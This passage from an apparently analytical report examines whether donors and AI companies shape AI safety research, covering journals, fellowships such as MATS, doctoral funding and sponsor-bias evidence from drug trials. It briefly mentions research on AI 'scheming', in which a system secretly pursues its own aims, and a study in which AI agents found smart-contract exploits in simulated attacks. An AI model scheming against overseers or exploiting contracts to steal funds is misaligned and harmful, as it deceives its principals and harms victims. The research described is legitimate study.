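The journal is more independent in its appointments. Eight senior editors control all scholarly decisions, including who joins or leaves their board, and two managing editors run operations. The donors have no formal role. The senior editors include professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London, who have reputations to protect outside AI safety. The Stanford professor, Benjamin Van Roy, also leads a team at Google DeepMind. But editors who choose their own successors can keep out people who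 disagree with them as effectively as any donor could. The journal has no members to vote them out, though an adviser can hear complaints against them as an ombudsman.

The advisers have closer ties to funders. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, Geoffrey Irving is chief scientist of Resolution, which received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and Jacob Tsimerman works on OpenAI's safety team. Advisers do not normally handle papers, but they can see the whole editorial process. An author who hopes for an OpenAI Foundation grant might therefore hesitate to submit a paper that criticises the Foundation's approach, even if Christiano would never hold it against her. The journal could avoid this by hiding individual submissions from any adviser who helps to make grants.

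An earlier announcement, *An alignment journal coming soon*, says that the journal will pay referees and attribute their reviews. Payment should attract outside experts who have no other reason to read the field's papers, and people who see a manuscript on the journal's website can volunteer to review it. But if referees' names are public, a young researcher may hesitate to criticise a senior colleague who evaluates grants. Referees can also look up the author, because every submission must already be on a preprint server under its author's name.

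The journal's editors have asked for negative results, including refutations of published work, which is a good sign if they publish them. They also require a paper to make a claim that would still matter without any particular model or dataset, and to be the most valuable thing at least some alignment researchers could read now. Someone who thinks alignment research is a mistake may find the second requirement hard to meet. The journal is also unlikely to review work on AI governance, and it normally rejects papers that test models without adding theory. Policy researchers and many experimenters will therefore still need other outlets, even if the journal becomes fully independent.

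### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is the closest thing AI safety has to a learned society. CDAC Network, an affiliated humanitarian group, traces the association's origins to the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Stuart Russell chaired a steering committee from May 2024, and the association became a non-profit that November. It has more than 2,000 members.

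At least one large donor supports the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026) lists a grant of $1.95 million for general support. To replace that sum, 2,000 members would each have to pay $975, or $325 a year if the grant lasted three years. The institute has its own fortune and does not depend on Coefficient Giving, so the association adds some variety to the field's sources of support. But both the institute and the association campaign on AI policy, so it is important to know whether the association could disagree with the institute and manage without its money.

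The evidence on elections is incomplete. CDAC Network reports that its director, Helen McElhinney, was appointed to the first Council, which develops the association's policies. A new society has to appoint its first leaders because it has few members to elect them, so how the second Council is chosen will be more informative.

Its conferences draw on a wide range of people. The first, in Paris in February 2025, was free, but people had to submit a statement of interest or a proposed talk and then be invited, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. The organisers therefore controlled who took part. Speakers at the 2026 meeting, also in Paris, included a founder of a digital policy centre and a human rights campaigner, according to Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris*. The Council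 committee on which McElhinney serves includes people from IBM, Hugging Face and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Many of these people probably have no grant from the main AI safety donors.

The online proceedings of IASEAI contain 58 items, dated July 2026. Of the 25 papers whose first authors fall alphabetically between Li and Scher, only about three have titles that are plainly about the risks of the most advanced AI systems. One of these proposes an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Other papers in the sample cover self-driving cars, companies' environmental policies, and foot complications in people with diabetes. The association has given the field a sizeable new conference if AI safety is defined broadly, but a narrow definition would include only about seven papers, assuming the rest of the proceedings are similar.

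AAAI's press publishes these proceedings. Its staff check formatting and register the papers after the conference has accepted them, so AAAI's name on the volume does not mean that AAAI's referees approved the contents. AAAI could strengthen its claim to independence by publishing how it chooses referees and how many of them have recent grants from its donors.

### One's own journals or other people's

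A sceptic could argue that a field proves its independence by publishing in general journals, whose editors do not rely on the field's donors for money. When a climate journal accepts a paper on global catastrophe, people with no stake in the field have judged it worth publishing. Acceptance by a specialist journal funded by the field's donors cannot provide that evidence, even if its editors are honest.

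General journals also have drawbacks. Their referees may miss errors in a subject they do not know, or reject a sound paper because its question seems strange. The journals can also steer a field towards questions that interest older disciplines, as staff at the Future of Humanity Institute felt that philosophy journals did. Machine-learning conferences have many referees outside the philanthropic network, but many of them work for AI companies, so a paper that criticises the industry may still be judged by people with a stake in its conclusions.

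A special track at a general conference is a useful compromise because specialists can gather their work in one place while an established society runs the conference. The proceedings listed in dblp's *40th AAAI 2026* include a Special Track on AI Alignment. Its organisers can still define alignment broadly, and one of its papers is about making image-recognition systems easier to explain. A specialist journal could get some of the same benefit by requiring every paper to have one referee from a general journal in a related subject.

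The share of work that counts as independently reviewed depends more on whether forum posts are included in the total than on whether a field's own donor-funded journal counts as independent. Suppose a field produces 100 papers in general journals and conferences in one year, 20 in its own donor-funded journal, 80 that appear only on arXiv, and 300 substantial forum posts. Without the posts, the independent share is 50% (100 of 200), or 60% if the donor-funded journal counts as independent. With the posts, the two figures are 20% and 24%.

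## Doctoral training and other routes into the fields

Most university scientists spend several years as doctoral students before they referee papers or sit on hiring committees. Many AI safety researchers start instead with a fellowship of about three months, funded by philanthropists or an AI company. The best known is MATS, formerly ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. According to its home page, *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, MATS has trained over 527 researchers since late 2021.

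The people who select and pay newcomers can determine most of a growing field's membership within ten years. Suppose a field of 1,000 researchers grows by 20% a year, while 5% of the remaining original members leave each year. After ten years it has about 6,200 researchers, of whom about 600, or 10%, were there at the start. The other 90% joined through the routes open during the decade, and some of them will choose the next recruits.

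In AI safety, new recruits can gain influence much sooner than that. Ryan Kidd took part in the MATS pilot, joined its staff immediately afterwards, and is now its co-executive director. Marius Hobbhahn, a MATS fellow in the winter of 2022–23, runs Apollo Research and has become a MATS mentor. Thomas Larsen, a fellow in 2022, has been a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to other newcomers. Coefficient Giving, which helps fund MATS, has also hired some MATS alumni.

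### Three measures of recruitment

The simplest measure is the number of students who complete a doctorate in the field each year. Completions are a better guide than enrolments because some students change topic or leave for a job. Johannes Treutlein, for example, was a MATS fellow in 2022, began a doctorate at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and has worked at Anthropic since 2024.

The other two measures are shares:

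Public share = doctoral students on university or public money ÷ all doctoral students in the field

Programme share = new researchers who enter through donor-funded or company-funded programmes ÷ all new researchers

The public share is stricter than the general indicator for doctoral training, which counts everyone whose stipend comes from outside the main funders. In a hypothetical group of 40 doctoral students, government studentships support 16, university scholarships 8, the Future of Life Institute 6, and a professor's grant from Coefficient Giving 10. The public share is 24 out of 40, or 60%. If Coefficient Giving is the only main funder, the general indicator is 75%, because it also includes the institute's six students. Looking only at who issues the payslips would give 85%, because the university also pays the ten students on the professor's grant.

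For the programme share, the most sensible way to handle people who use several routes is to count each person once, by their first paid research in the field. Treutlein would then count as a MATS entrant and not as a doctoral student. Without such a rule, the count would be too high. Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, studied the online profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships and found that 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship. The nine programmes' separate totals add up to 665, presumably because some people attended two of them.

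### Doctorates

Public money for doctorates in AI is plentiful, but little of it is specifically for safety. In 2022 the British government's research funder announced £117 million for Centres for Doctoral Training in AI. It planned 10 to 15 centres, each with at least 50 students, normally funded for four years. Universities choose the students. The centres' subjects include health, farming, defence and the creative industries, as well as "responsible and trustworthy" AI, so the number of students doing AI safety research might be anywhere from a few to all 500 or more, depending on how broadly it is defined. In the United States, the National Science Foundation's graduate fellowships go to about 2,000 new students a year across all the sciences, or about 16% of applicants.

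Donors also pay for doctorates. The Future of Life Institute's Vitalik Buterin fellowships support doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who work on existential risks from AI. Coefficient Giving has offered scholarships for doctoral study and grants for people changing careers, and calls such funding one of the most effective ways to increase the number of technical researchers.

A donor has less control over a doctorate than over a programme it runs itself, because a university must admit the student and examiners must pass her thesis. A student the donor turns down can still do the same research on a public studentship. But a donor that funds only theses on certain questions can lead more students to study those questions, without having any say over the answers.

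Doctoral students of existential risk usually earn their degrees in an established discipline. A student of food supplies after a nuclear war might take a doctorate in earth science or agriculture, and a student of duties to future generations might take one in philosophy. University records list the discipline, so counting these students would require searching the titles and abstracts of theses and then reading the doubtful ones. This search would miss most work on nuclear war, as Jehn and colleagues' search of the research literature did.

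This arrangement should help intellectual independence, because the examiners come from a discipline that does not rely on the field's donors. Afterwards, however, the graduate must compete for jobs against people whose work is more central to that discipline. Donor-backed organisations can also influence the choice of topic within an ordinary degree. MATS refers students who are planning a thesis to Effective Thesis, a service that helps them find a "high-impact topic" and a mentor.

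### Fellowships and courses

The shorter routes differ from doctorates mainly in who does the choosing.

| Route | Who selects | Who pays | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Centres for Doctoral Training in AI | Universities | Mostly government | Usually four years |
| Vitalik Buterin fellowships | Future of Life Institute, as well as a university | Future of Life Institute | Part or all of a doctorate or postdoctoral post |
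| Coefficient Giving scholarships | Coefficient Giving, as well as a university | Its donors | Part or all of a doctorate |
| BlueDot Impact courses | BlueDot | Mostly philanthropists | Short online courses |
| MATS | Its mentors, after screening by staff and software | Philanthropists | 10 to 12 weeks, with an optional 6 to 12 months more |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | OpenAI | OpenAI | Just under five months |
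| Anthropic Fellows | Anthropic | Anthropic | Several months |

BlueDot's courses have trained more than 4,500 people, according to Coefficient Giving, and fellowships have recruited from them since the beginning. Kidd says in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that the MATS pilot had no open applications and took people nominated from the course that became BlueDot. He still advises applicants to take a BlueDot course. BlueDot now also gives career grants, so a newcomer could take its course, win a place at MATS and then get a grant to continue, with Coefficient Giving supplying much of the money at every step.

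Other fellowships also depend on Open Philanthropy, which granted $2.3 million to ERA for its AI fellowships in 2025. About 20% of the ERA fellows in Clay's data went on to another fellowship, compared with 7% of MATS fellows.

The OpenAI Safety Fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support and a mentor from the company, and can work remotely or in a shared office in Berkeley. In return, OpenAI (2026) expects a substantial piece of work, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. Fellows get credits for using OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems. The priority subjects include ethics and privacy, so some fellows would not count as AI safety researchers under a narrow definition.

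The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced the programme hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams. A third had closed in February 2026. Applications, mentors and office space take time to arrange, so the timing does not prove that the fellowship was a public relations exercise. But a fellow who leaves after five months has far less influence within OpenAI than a permanent team, and the company can end a pilot programme more easily than it can close a department.

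Anthropic's programme also pairs outsiders with company mentors, and it overlaps with MATS. In a joint project from December 2025, fellows tested whether AI agents could steal money by exploiting flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that move cryptocurrency automatically. In simulated attacks on contracts that thieves had already robbed, two of Anthropic's models and one of OpenAI's together found exploits worth $4.6 million. Company fellows can evidently publish worrying results about their sponsor's products. But this result was fairly comfortable for Anthropic because it concerned misuse by criminals and also affected a competitor.

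### How MATS chooses its fellows

MATS began as a side project of students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, who wanted a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. Coefficient Giving dates its first grant, of $250,000, to 2019. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now has a few dozen full-time staff and cohorts of about 100, and moved to three cohorts a year in 2026.

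Philanthropists pay for all this. Open Philanthropy granted $3.4 million for the sixth and seventh programmes and later recommended another $2.3 million for research by the winter 2024–25 cohort. Fellows in the summer of 2026 received a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, plus housing and meals.

Applicants to that summer's cohort first completed a general application, which took an hour or two. According to an unsigned analysis of MATS admissions data, roughly 2,200 people applied, and a language model removed those who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Language models then graded the remaining applications, and about 600 people went on to apply to particular mentors. The mentors ranked their own applicants, and about 120 received offers. Depending on the mentor, MATS also used references, coding tests, trial tasks and interviews. One mentor, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, sets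 a research task that takes about ten hours.

For experimental research, the score that decided who reached the mentors was:

Score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS multiplied an applicant's research mark by 1 if her experience directly matched the projects she applied for, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area, and by 0.60 if it was distant. Suppose two applicants earn 80 out of 100 on every part, but one has directly matching experience and the other has distant experience. The first gets a total of 80, and the second gets 64 (24 for research, plus 28 and 12 for the other parts). A perfect research mark would raise the second applicant's total only to 70.

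This is a reasonable way to fill a 12-week project, because there is little time to teach the basics. But it makes entry harder for good researchers from distant subjects, who may be the most likely to question how the field usually works. The multiplier is based on experience, not opinions, so a machine-learning expert who doubted that AI was dangerous would not be marked down at this stage.

Opinions may matter more elsewhere in the process. MATS tells applicants it wants people who are "genuinely committed to alignment, security, and responsible governance" and who already know the main arguments about risks from AI. MATS also says there that it has "no financial stake in the AI industry" because it is a philanthropically funded non-profit. That is true of the organisation, but many of the mentors who make the final choices work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. MATS therefore counts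 as donor-funded in the programme share, although company employees choose many of its fellows.

### Checking the success rate

Most of the evidence on MATS's results comes from MATS itself. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving, who disclosed that his wife works at MATS, wrote in March 2026 that the programme admits 4–7% of applicants and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. The admission rate is consistent with the unsigned analysis, which gives 120 offers for 2,200 applicants, or 5.5%.

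The employment figure is less reliable. By August 2026 the home page gave it as 80%, not "over 80%", and did not say that the work was full-time. In an earlier announcement, MATS applied the 80% only to alumni who finished before 2025, which leaves out the newest and largest groups. The total number of researchers also varies slightly, from more than 450 in that announcement to 446 in a later one.

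Results for one cohort show how much the definition matters. MATS followed up scholars from its spring 2024 extension and found that 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months, while another 22% were doing some safety-related work. The combined 83% is close to the advertised rate, but only the 61% match Berger's description. Some of the others may have found full-time safety work later, so the rate for older alumni could well be higher.

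In the same follow-up, a third of the cohort were doing independent research, 22% were studying for doctorates and 17% had not found a job. Only 6% worked at technical safety organisations, and another 6% were building their skills in industry outside safety. Independent researchers usually live on grants, so many of those who stayed in the field probably still depended on the field's donors.

Clay's analysis is the best outside check. It covered alumni of the nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS, and also found that about 80% still worked in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. About 4.5% worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. But Clay judged by eye what counted as AI safety, used AI tools to extract some of the data, and calls the results preliminary. His sample also includes only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, which those who had left the field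 might not do. Readers of his post who work in the area were surprised that so many had stayed.

If 80% is right for all alumni, about 420 former MATS fellows work in the field. In an online discussion, Kidd put the field's size at 2,000 to 4,000 full-time staff, so former fellows would make up 11–21% of it. MATS claimed 450 alumni around September 2025, and 80% of them would be about a third of the narrower count of about 1,100 staff for that month. Even the lower figures are high for a single programme. The share for all donor-funded and company-funded programmes must be larger, since MATS accounts for only about a third of the people in Clay's data.

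### Filling a gap or going round the universities

On a favourable reading, donors funded these programmes because universities were not training AI safety researchers. A student who starts a four-year doctorate in autumn 2026 will finish in 2030, when the AI models she began with will be obsolete. There are also few professors who could supervise her. MATS offers about 100 mentors per cohort, several times the number of technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

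MATS also sends people to universities. It recommends a master's degree or doctorate with a strong supervisor as preparation, and Kidd says staying in academia is a strong option for many people. About 15% of fellows already have a doctorate, while 20% have not finished an undergraduate degree and would have had to wait years for a doctoral place.

The programme also provides more training than "12 weeks" suggests. With three cohorts of 100 a year, the main programme provides about 69 years of full-time research training annually. If three-quarters of the fellows stay for a six-month extension, as 75 of 98 did in one cohort, that adds roughly 110 years. The total is about what a university department with 180 doctoral students would provide.

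One criticism of short fellowships is that they keep newcomers away from the people most likely to teach them to disagree. A doctoral student can read widely, abandon a bad idea and argue with professors who think her subject is misguided, whereas a fellow has 10 to 12 weeks to produce a result within a mentor's line of research. The mentor who chose her will also write her reference. In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, respondents credited their success to a stronger CV, professional connections or a mentor's reference 75 times, and to better research or technical skills 32 times. Successful alumni were more likely to respond, but the answers suggest that the programme certifies people at least as much as it trains them.

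Universities do not reliably teach dissent either. A doctoral supervisor has power over a student's career for four years, compared with three months for a MATS mentor, and may depend on the same donors. A MATS fellow who dislikes her mentor's approach can leave and be working for someone else a month later. MATS also tries to support rival approaches. Kidd compares it to an index fund, and one recent mentor, David Krueger, founded an organisation concerned with public advocacy on AI. However, most of the people taking these different approaches already think advanced AI could be catastrophic, and a university department would be more likely to include some who do not.

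A shortage of supervisors now explains the preference for short programmes better than a lack of money does. Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants in 2025 would have covered the whole British doctoral scheme, which allows at most about $300,000 per student, or $75,000 a year. MATS's stipend and computing budget come to $27,000 for 12 weeks, equivalent to $117,000 a year before housing, meals and staff. Short programmes therefore cost less per recruit but more per month of training. Donors could reduce the shortage of supervisors by paying for professorships, although those would take years to produce graduates.

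The two readings differ on what fellows would have done without a fellowship. MATS could test this by using its records to compare applicants who narrowly received an offer from a mentor with those who narrowly missed one. Suppose that three years later, 80% of the first group and 60% of the second work in AI safety. The programme would then account for 20 of the 80 percentage points. If 10% of those admitted and 30% of those rejected had started doctorates, the programme would probably be drawing people away from universities, whereas equal shares would mean that it was not.

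The bottom of each mentor's list is the best place to estimate the effect of an offer. The earlier cut-off, at about 600 applicants, is sharper, but at most about one in five applicants just above it later received an offer. A true effect of 20 percentage points would therefore appear as a difference of at most 4 points, which is too small to detect with one cohort.

To find out whether short programmes discourage dissent, MATS could ask all applicants how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and which research they consider worthless, then ask them again two years later. If successful applicants already shared their mentors' views when they applied, selection would explain the agreement. If they moved towards their mentors' views and applicants who narrowly missed out did not, the programme would be the more likely cause. Doctoral students in the field could answer the same questions at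 the start and end of their studies, which would show whether universities discourage dissent any less.

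## Whether funders shape what is studied and concluded

Researchers in existential risk and AI safety often hold the same opinions as the donors who fund them. The donors may have selected people who already agreed with them, the researchers may have adjusted their work to suit the donors, or the same evidence may have persuaded both. Critics worry most that researchers adjust their work, but much of their evidence would look the same if donors had only selected people who already agreed. The best measurements of a sponsor's effect on results come from drug trials, whose sponsors have a product to sell.

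### Why funding shares cannot settle the question

Suppose one funder supplies 72% of a field's money, as Coefficient Giving did in AI safety in 2025, and believes that AI is the greatest danger of the century. Suppose also that a hypothetical survey finds that 80% of its grantees agree. Each explanation could account for that result.

| Explanation | Grantees who agreed before the grant | Grantees who agree now | Other researchers who agreed then | Other researchers who agree now |
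|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 80% | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Adjustment | 40% | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Shared evidence | 40% | 80% | 40% | 80% |

The concentration index and the survey result are the same in all three cases. Telling the cases apart requires a record of opinions from before the grant and a comparison group that received no money.

The remedy depends on why researchers agree with their funder, and none is needed if evidence explains the agreement. Long, secure contracts protect researchers who would otherwise adjust their conclusions to suit the funder, but they do little about a funder that supports only people who agree with it. In that case, the field needs other people to choose the grantees.

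A funder can change what a field concludes without changing any researcher's mind, through its choice of which grants to renew. Suppose a field starts with 50 researchers on each side of a question, and in each round its only funder renews the grants of 90% of those who agree with it and 50% of those who don't. After three rounds, about 36 researchers who agree and 6 who disagree remain, so roughly 85% of the field agrees with the funder.

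### The techno-utopian approach

The best-known criticism of the donors' influence comes from Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who released a paper in 2021 on what they call the "techno-utopian approach". A later version appeared as a book chapter. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) describes the approach as a combination of three beliefs. Transhumanism holds that it would be valuable for people to become, or give way to, beings with longer and richer lives. Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, whoever enjoys it. Strong longtermism holds that, in at least some situations, people should choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future.

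Together these beliefs give the future enormous weight. Bostrom estimated that our region of the universe could support 10³⁸ simulated minds per century. By that estimate, reducing the chance of losing one such century by one in a billion billion would be worth 10²⁰ lives, more than ten billion times the number of people alive today. Bostrom's typology also counts a failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe, so a billion years in which people live sustainably and equitably but without major technical progress would fall into the same category as extinction.

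Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people share these values. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family that includes utilitarianism. They also argue that the values affect practical advice. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord ranks AI as the largest existential risk of the next hundred years, yet he recommends research on making advanced AI safe over delaying or stopping its development. Someone who valued technological progress less might draw the opposite conclusion from the same estimate.

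The evidence that the approach dominates the field is strong for the founding texts and popular books, but much weaker for the research as a whole. Cremer and Kemp point out that two of Bostrom's papers have 1,046 citations between them, that the best-known popular books share his vision, and that Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy echoed it in his writing. The later *Excerpts from Doing EA Better on x-risk methodology* also calls it the most prominent approach to existential risk in effective altruism. But citing a paper does not imply agreeing with it, and Cremer and Kemp cite both of Bostrom's papers themselves. In the bibliometric map by Jehn and colleagues, transhumanism is one of ten clusters.

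Bostrom published the approach's central ideas in 2002 and 2003, more than a decade before Open Philanthropy began to fund AI safety, so its money cannot have created the approach. At first, the influence probably ran from researchers to donors. Donors may since have kept the approach prominent by supporting people who already accepted it.

### The attempt to stop the paper

Cremer (2021), in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, described how reviewers responded to a paper she co-wrote. More than 20 people reviewed it before publication, about half of them chosen because they were likely to be sceptical, and the public version was the 28th. Many reviewers disagreed politely and improved the argument. Others tried to prevent publication, largely, she wrote, because they feared offending funders. Senior scholars privately told her and her co-author that criticising central figures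 in effective altruism could cost them funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Some of the same people insisted that the field was intellectually diverse and welcomed criticism.

Cremer added that she and Kemp "don't know if these concerns are warranted". Her account is first-hand evidence that colleagues were afraid, but she reports no threat from a funder. Funders can still affect the literature without making threats if senior scholars discourage a paper because they fear how a grant officer would react.

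The testimony has weaknesses. The scholars are unnamed, so nobody has heard their side, and a reviewer who thought the paper was bad would also have argued against publishing it. A later commenter noted that Émile Torres, a harsh public critic of longtermism, was originally a co-author, which could explain some of the hostility. However, several people thanked Cremer and Kemp privately and said they would not have dared to write the paper. One anonymous commenter expected open disagreement to end any chance of a job or grant from effective altruist organisations, and a count of published papers would miss criticism withheld for that reason.

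### The replies

Several funders replied beneath Cremer's post. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, offered to help find money for critical work. Another grantmaker wrote that he would not count such criticism as "a black mark" against the authors or their institutions in his decisions. A third said that whoever had predicted that funders would be angry "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, which includes the Long-Term Future Fund, said it was interested in paying for critiques.

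These promises were easy to make once the paper had attracted attention. The funders' later conduct is better evidence, and some of it is in their favor. Open Philanthropy paid for the literature review by Jehn and colleagues, which Kemp co-wrote. But Kemp was already a well-known scholar, so his case is weak evidence of how a funder would treat a student who made the same criticisms.

The most substantial reply came from a commenter called Rubi, who argued that the paper covered too much and often asserted points without defending them. In particular, Rubi thought it passed over the case for differential technological development, the speeding up of protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Funders may reasonably decline to support poor criticism, as they do other poor work. Cremer replied that a critique of a whole approach has to be broad, and that nobody asks authors with orthodox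 views to answer every possible objection.

This disagreement is hard to resolve because a funder's judgement of quality may depend on whether the funder likes the conclusion. To measure any such effect, researchers could write two versions of a short paper with identical methods and opposite conclusions, and send each version to a random half of a group of grant evaluators. Any difference in the average ratings would be due to the conclusion.

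Other commenters doubted that academia does better. One with long experience in universities wrote that many disciplines, especially in the humanities, have bad intellectual and political cultures, and that some forum reports are better than published papers. That may be true, and hiring committees have orthodoxies too. But a philosopher rejected by one department can apply to many others, while an AI safety researcher rejected by the largest funder has few comparable alternatives. Universities may therefore support more variety overall, even if each department is just as conformist.

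### Strategy, culture and monoculture

Campos and Schiff think it hard to overstate the importance of Open Philanthropy's money. The funder had granted the field $330 million by 2023, which they write let it express its "strategic preferences and ideology through numerous channels". They also describe a shift in the field that began in 2015 and 2016. People around MIRI expected AI abilities to jump suddenly and thought that making such systems safe would be extremely difficult. Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano expected more gradual progress and saw more use in experiments on existing systems, and their view gained support as Open Philanthropy's grants arrived.

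All three explanations fit this episode. Open Philanthropy may have selected researchers who shared Karnofsky's expectations. Some researchers may have taken up experiments because experiments attracted grants. And AI systems were improving quickly, which gave experimenters more to study regardless of who paid them. Campos and Schiff also suggest that the movement's close ties to AI companies may stop its main organisations from funding work that seems too hostile to industry leaders. This is plausible, but they give no example of a project that lost funding for that reason.

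Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who called AI safety a near-monoculture, object mainly to the questions the field studies. In their 2023 *Science* article, *AI safety on whose terms?*, they argue that the prevailing technical agenda cannot address critical questions about safety. They favour a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies AI systems together with the people and institutions that use them. Campos and Schiff trace the monoculture partly to the rationalist community's norms of discussion and its preference for calculation. If they are right, new donors might change very little, because the researchers would keep those habits.

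Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied the community's "epistemic culture", the shared practices through which it produces and spreads knowledge. They examined web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions, and concluded that community-building and research reinforce each other. The team began work at Princeton in spring 2022. Ahmed (2023), in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture*, explains that they first identified which research, fellowships and institutions were receiving money, and then described what that money had produced. She adds that a growing number of newcomers have no link to effective altruism but still have to pass through institutions that the community shaped.

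This method can describe the culture but cannot isolate the effect of money, because the team sampled funded projects and did not compare them with projects that funders had rejected. Ahmed left open whether the field's ideas would crowd out others. The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, among papers with a critical outlook. According to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's editors argued that the power and wealth of a few industrialists seem to limit what computer scientists can publish in mainstream outlets.

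A field could also lean towards its donors' views for reasons unrelated to funding, and that bias would remain even if grants were awarded at random. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports on a paper that compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with the flawed studies of ape language 50 years ago. The paper raises concerns that people who sincerely fear AI may read too much into alarming behaviour, and that a small, overlapping group writes most of the papers.

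### What drug trials show

Medical researchers have much better data on sponsors. Most reports of clinical trials name their funders, and trials of similar treatments are alike enough to compare. Since the mid-1990s, analysts have published hundreds of studies testing whether industry funding affects trial results.

Cochrane, known for systematic reviews of medical evidence, combined 48 of these studies in 2012. Industry-funded research was 1.32 times as likely to report a positive outcome (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 1.44), according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. If 50% of independently funded trials favoured a treatment, about 66% of industry-funded trials would. Lundh and colleagues updated the review in 2017 with 75 studies that compared more than 8,000 trials. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and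 the Body of Medical Science* reports that they reached the same or similar results.

Poor methods do not seem to explain the difference. The 2012 review found that industry-funded trials did about as well as others on standard checks for bias, but their conclusions more often went beyond their data. A referee who looked only at the design would miss that mismatch. Companies can also test a drug against a weak alternative or leave disappointing results unpublished.

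Even here, some of the effect could arise without bias. A company pays for large trials of drugs that did well in small ones, so its drugs should succeed more often than chance would predict. Trials comparing two rival drugs could help separate this explanation from bias. If each maker usually finds that its own drug is better, shared evidence cannot account for both results.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* included 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. The first rate is only 1.15 times the second, although the odds ratio of 2.9 can make the difference look threefold. Highly cited trials are also unusual, since successful treatments probably attract more citations.

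Some studies find no significant effect. Five of eleven studies on surgery found a link between sponsorship and positive results, and six did not. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* found no significant link in 67 trials of bacteria and related ingredients added to infant formula. In that study, 32 of the 40 industry-funded trials reached a positive conclusion (80%), compared with 7 of the 11 that declared other funding (64%). The ratio of these two rates is 1.26, close to Cochrane's 1.32. With only 11 trials in the second group, the study could easily have missed a real effect of the usual size.

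### Donors with no product to sell

Cochrane's figure is not an estimate for philanthropy. Coefficient Giving does not earn more if AI turns out to be dangerous, and a donor who wants to reduce danger wastes money by believing false alarms. However, a philanthropist can be attached to a cause, and the careers of staff at a programme on AI risk depend on the risk being serious. The OpenAI Foundation is closer to a drug company because its wealth is in OpenAI. Even for company funding, there is less evidence outside clinical trials, as *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* points out about basic research.

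Philanthropic funders probably resemble industry funders more in their influence over topics than in their influence over results. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri et al., 2018) reviewed 36 studies. In 19 of them, researchers compared topics across sponsors and found that industry favoured subjects it could commercialise. Another seven used companies' internal documents, and ten used surveys or interviews with researchers. Philanthropists don't need to commercialise anything, but they still prefer some questions to others and can usually get more work on those questions by paying for it.

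*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), however, found that when the US National Institutes of Health offered money for particular topics, biomedical scientists required a substantial amount of expected funding to change direction even slightly. Senior researchers have laboratories and reputations tied to a subject, so funders are more likely to select those who already work on a topic than to persuade others to switch to it. This may not apply to a recent graduate on a three-month fellowship, who has much less to give up.

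A dispute about a survey shows how a funder's outlook might influence research through the wording of questions. AI Impacts, a group with funding from Open Philanthropy and other effective altruist sources, invited about 20,000 AI researchers to take part, and 2,778 did (14%). Half of them put the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to answer because many questions took an "existential-risk perspective". To answer some of them, respondents had to assume that AI would one day outperform humans at every task. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face complained that the survey had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

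Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that at least one survey should ask researchers about extinction. She also pointed out that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction. It is unclear from the funding link whether donors influenced the wording or supported people who would have written it anyway. AI Impacts could test how much the wording matters by asking its critics to draft an alternative version and sending it to a random half of the sample. If both halves gave nearly the same answers, the complaint about framing would be much weaker.

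### Agenda overlap

An outsider can measure influence over topics by comparing a funder's call for proposals with the papers that follow. The share of papers that match the call is not enough, because the funder may have chosen a subject that was already growing. A better measure subtracts the change among similar researchers who received no money:

Agenda shift = (G₂ − G₁) − (N₂ − N₁)

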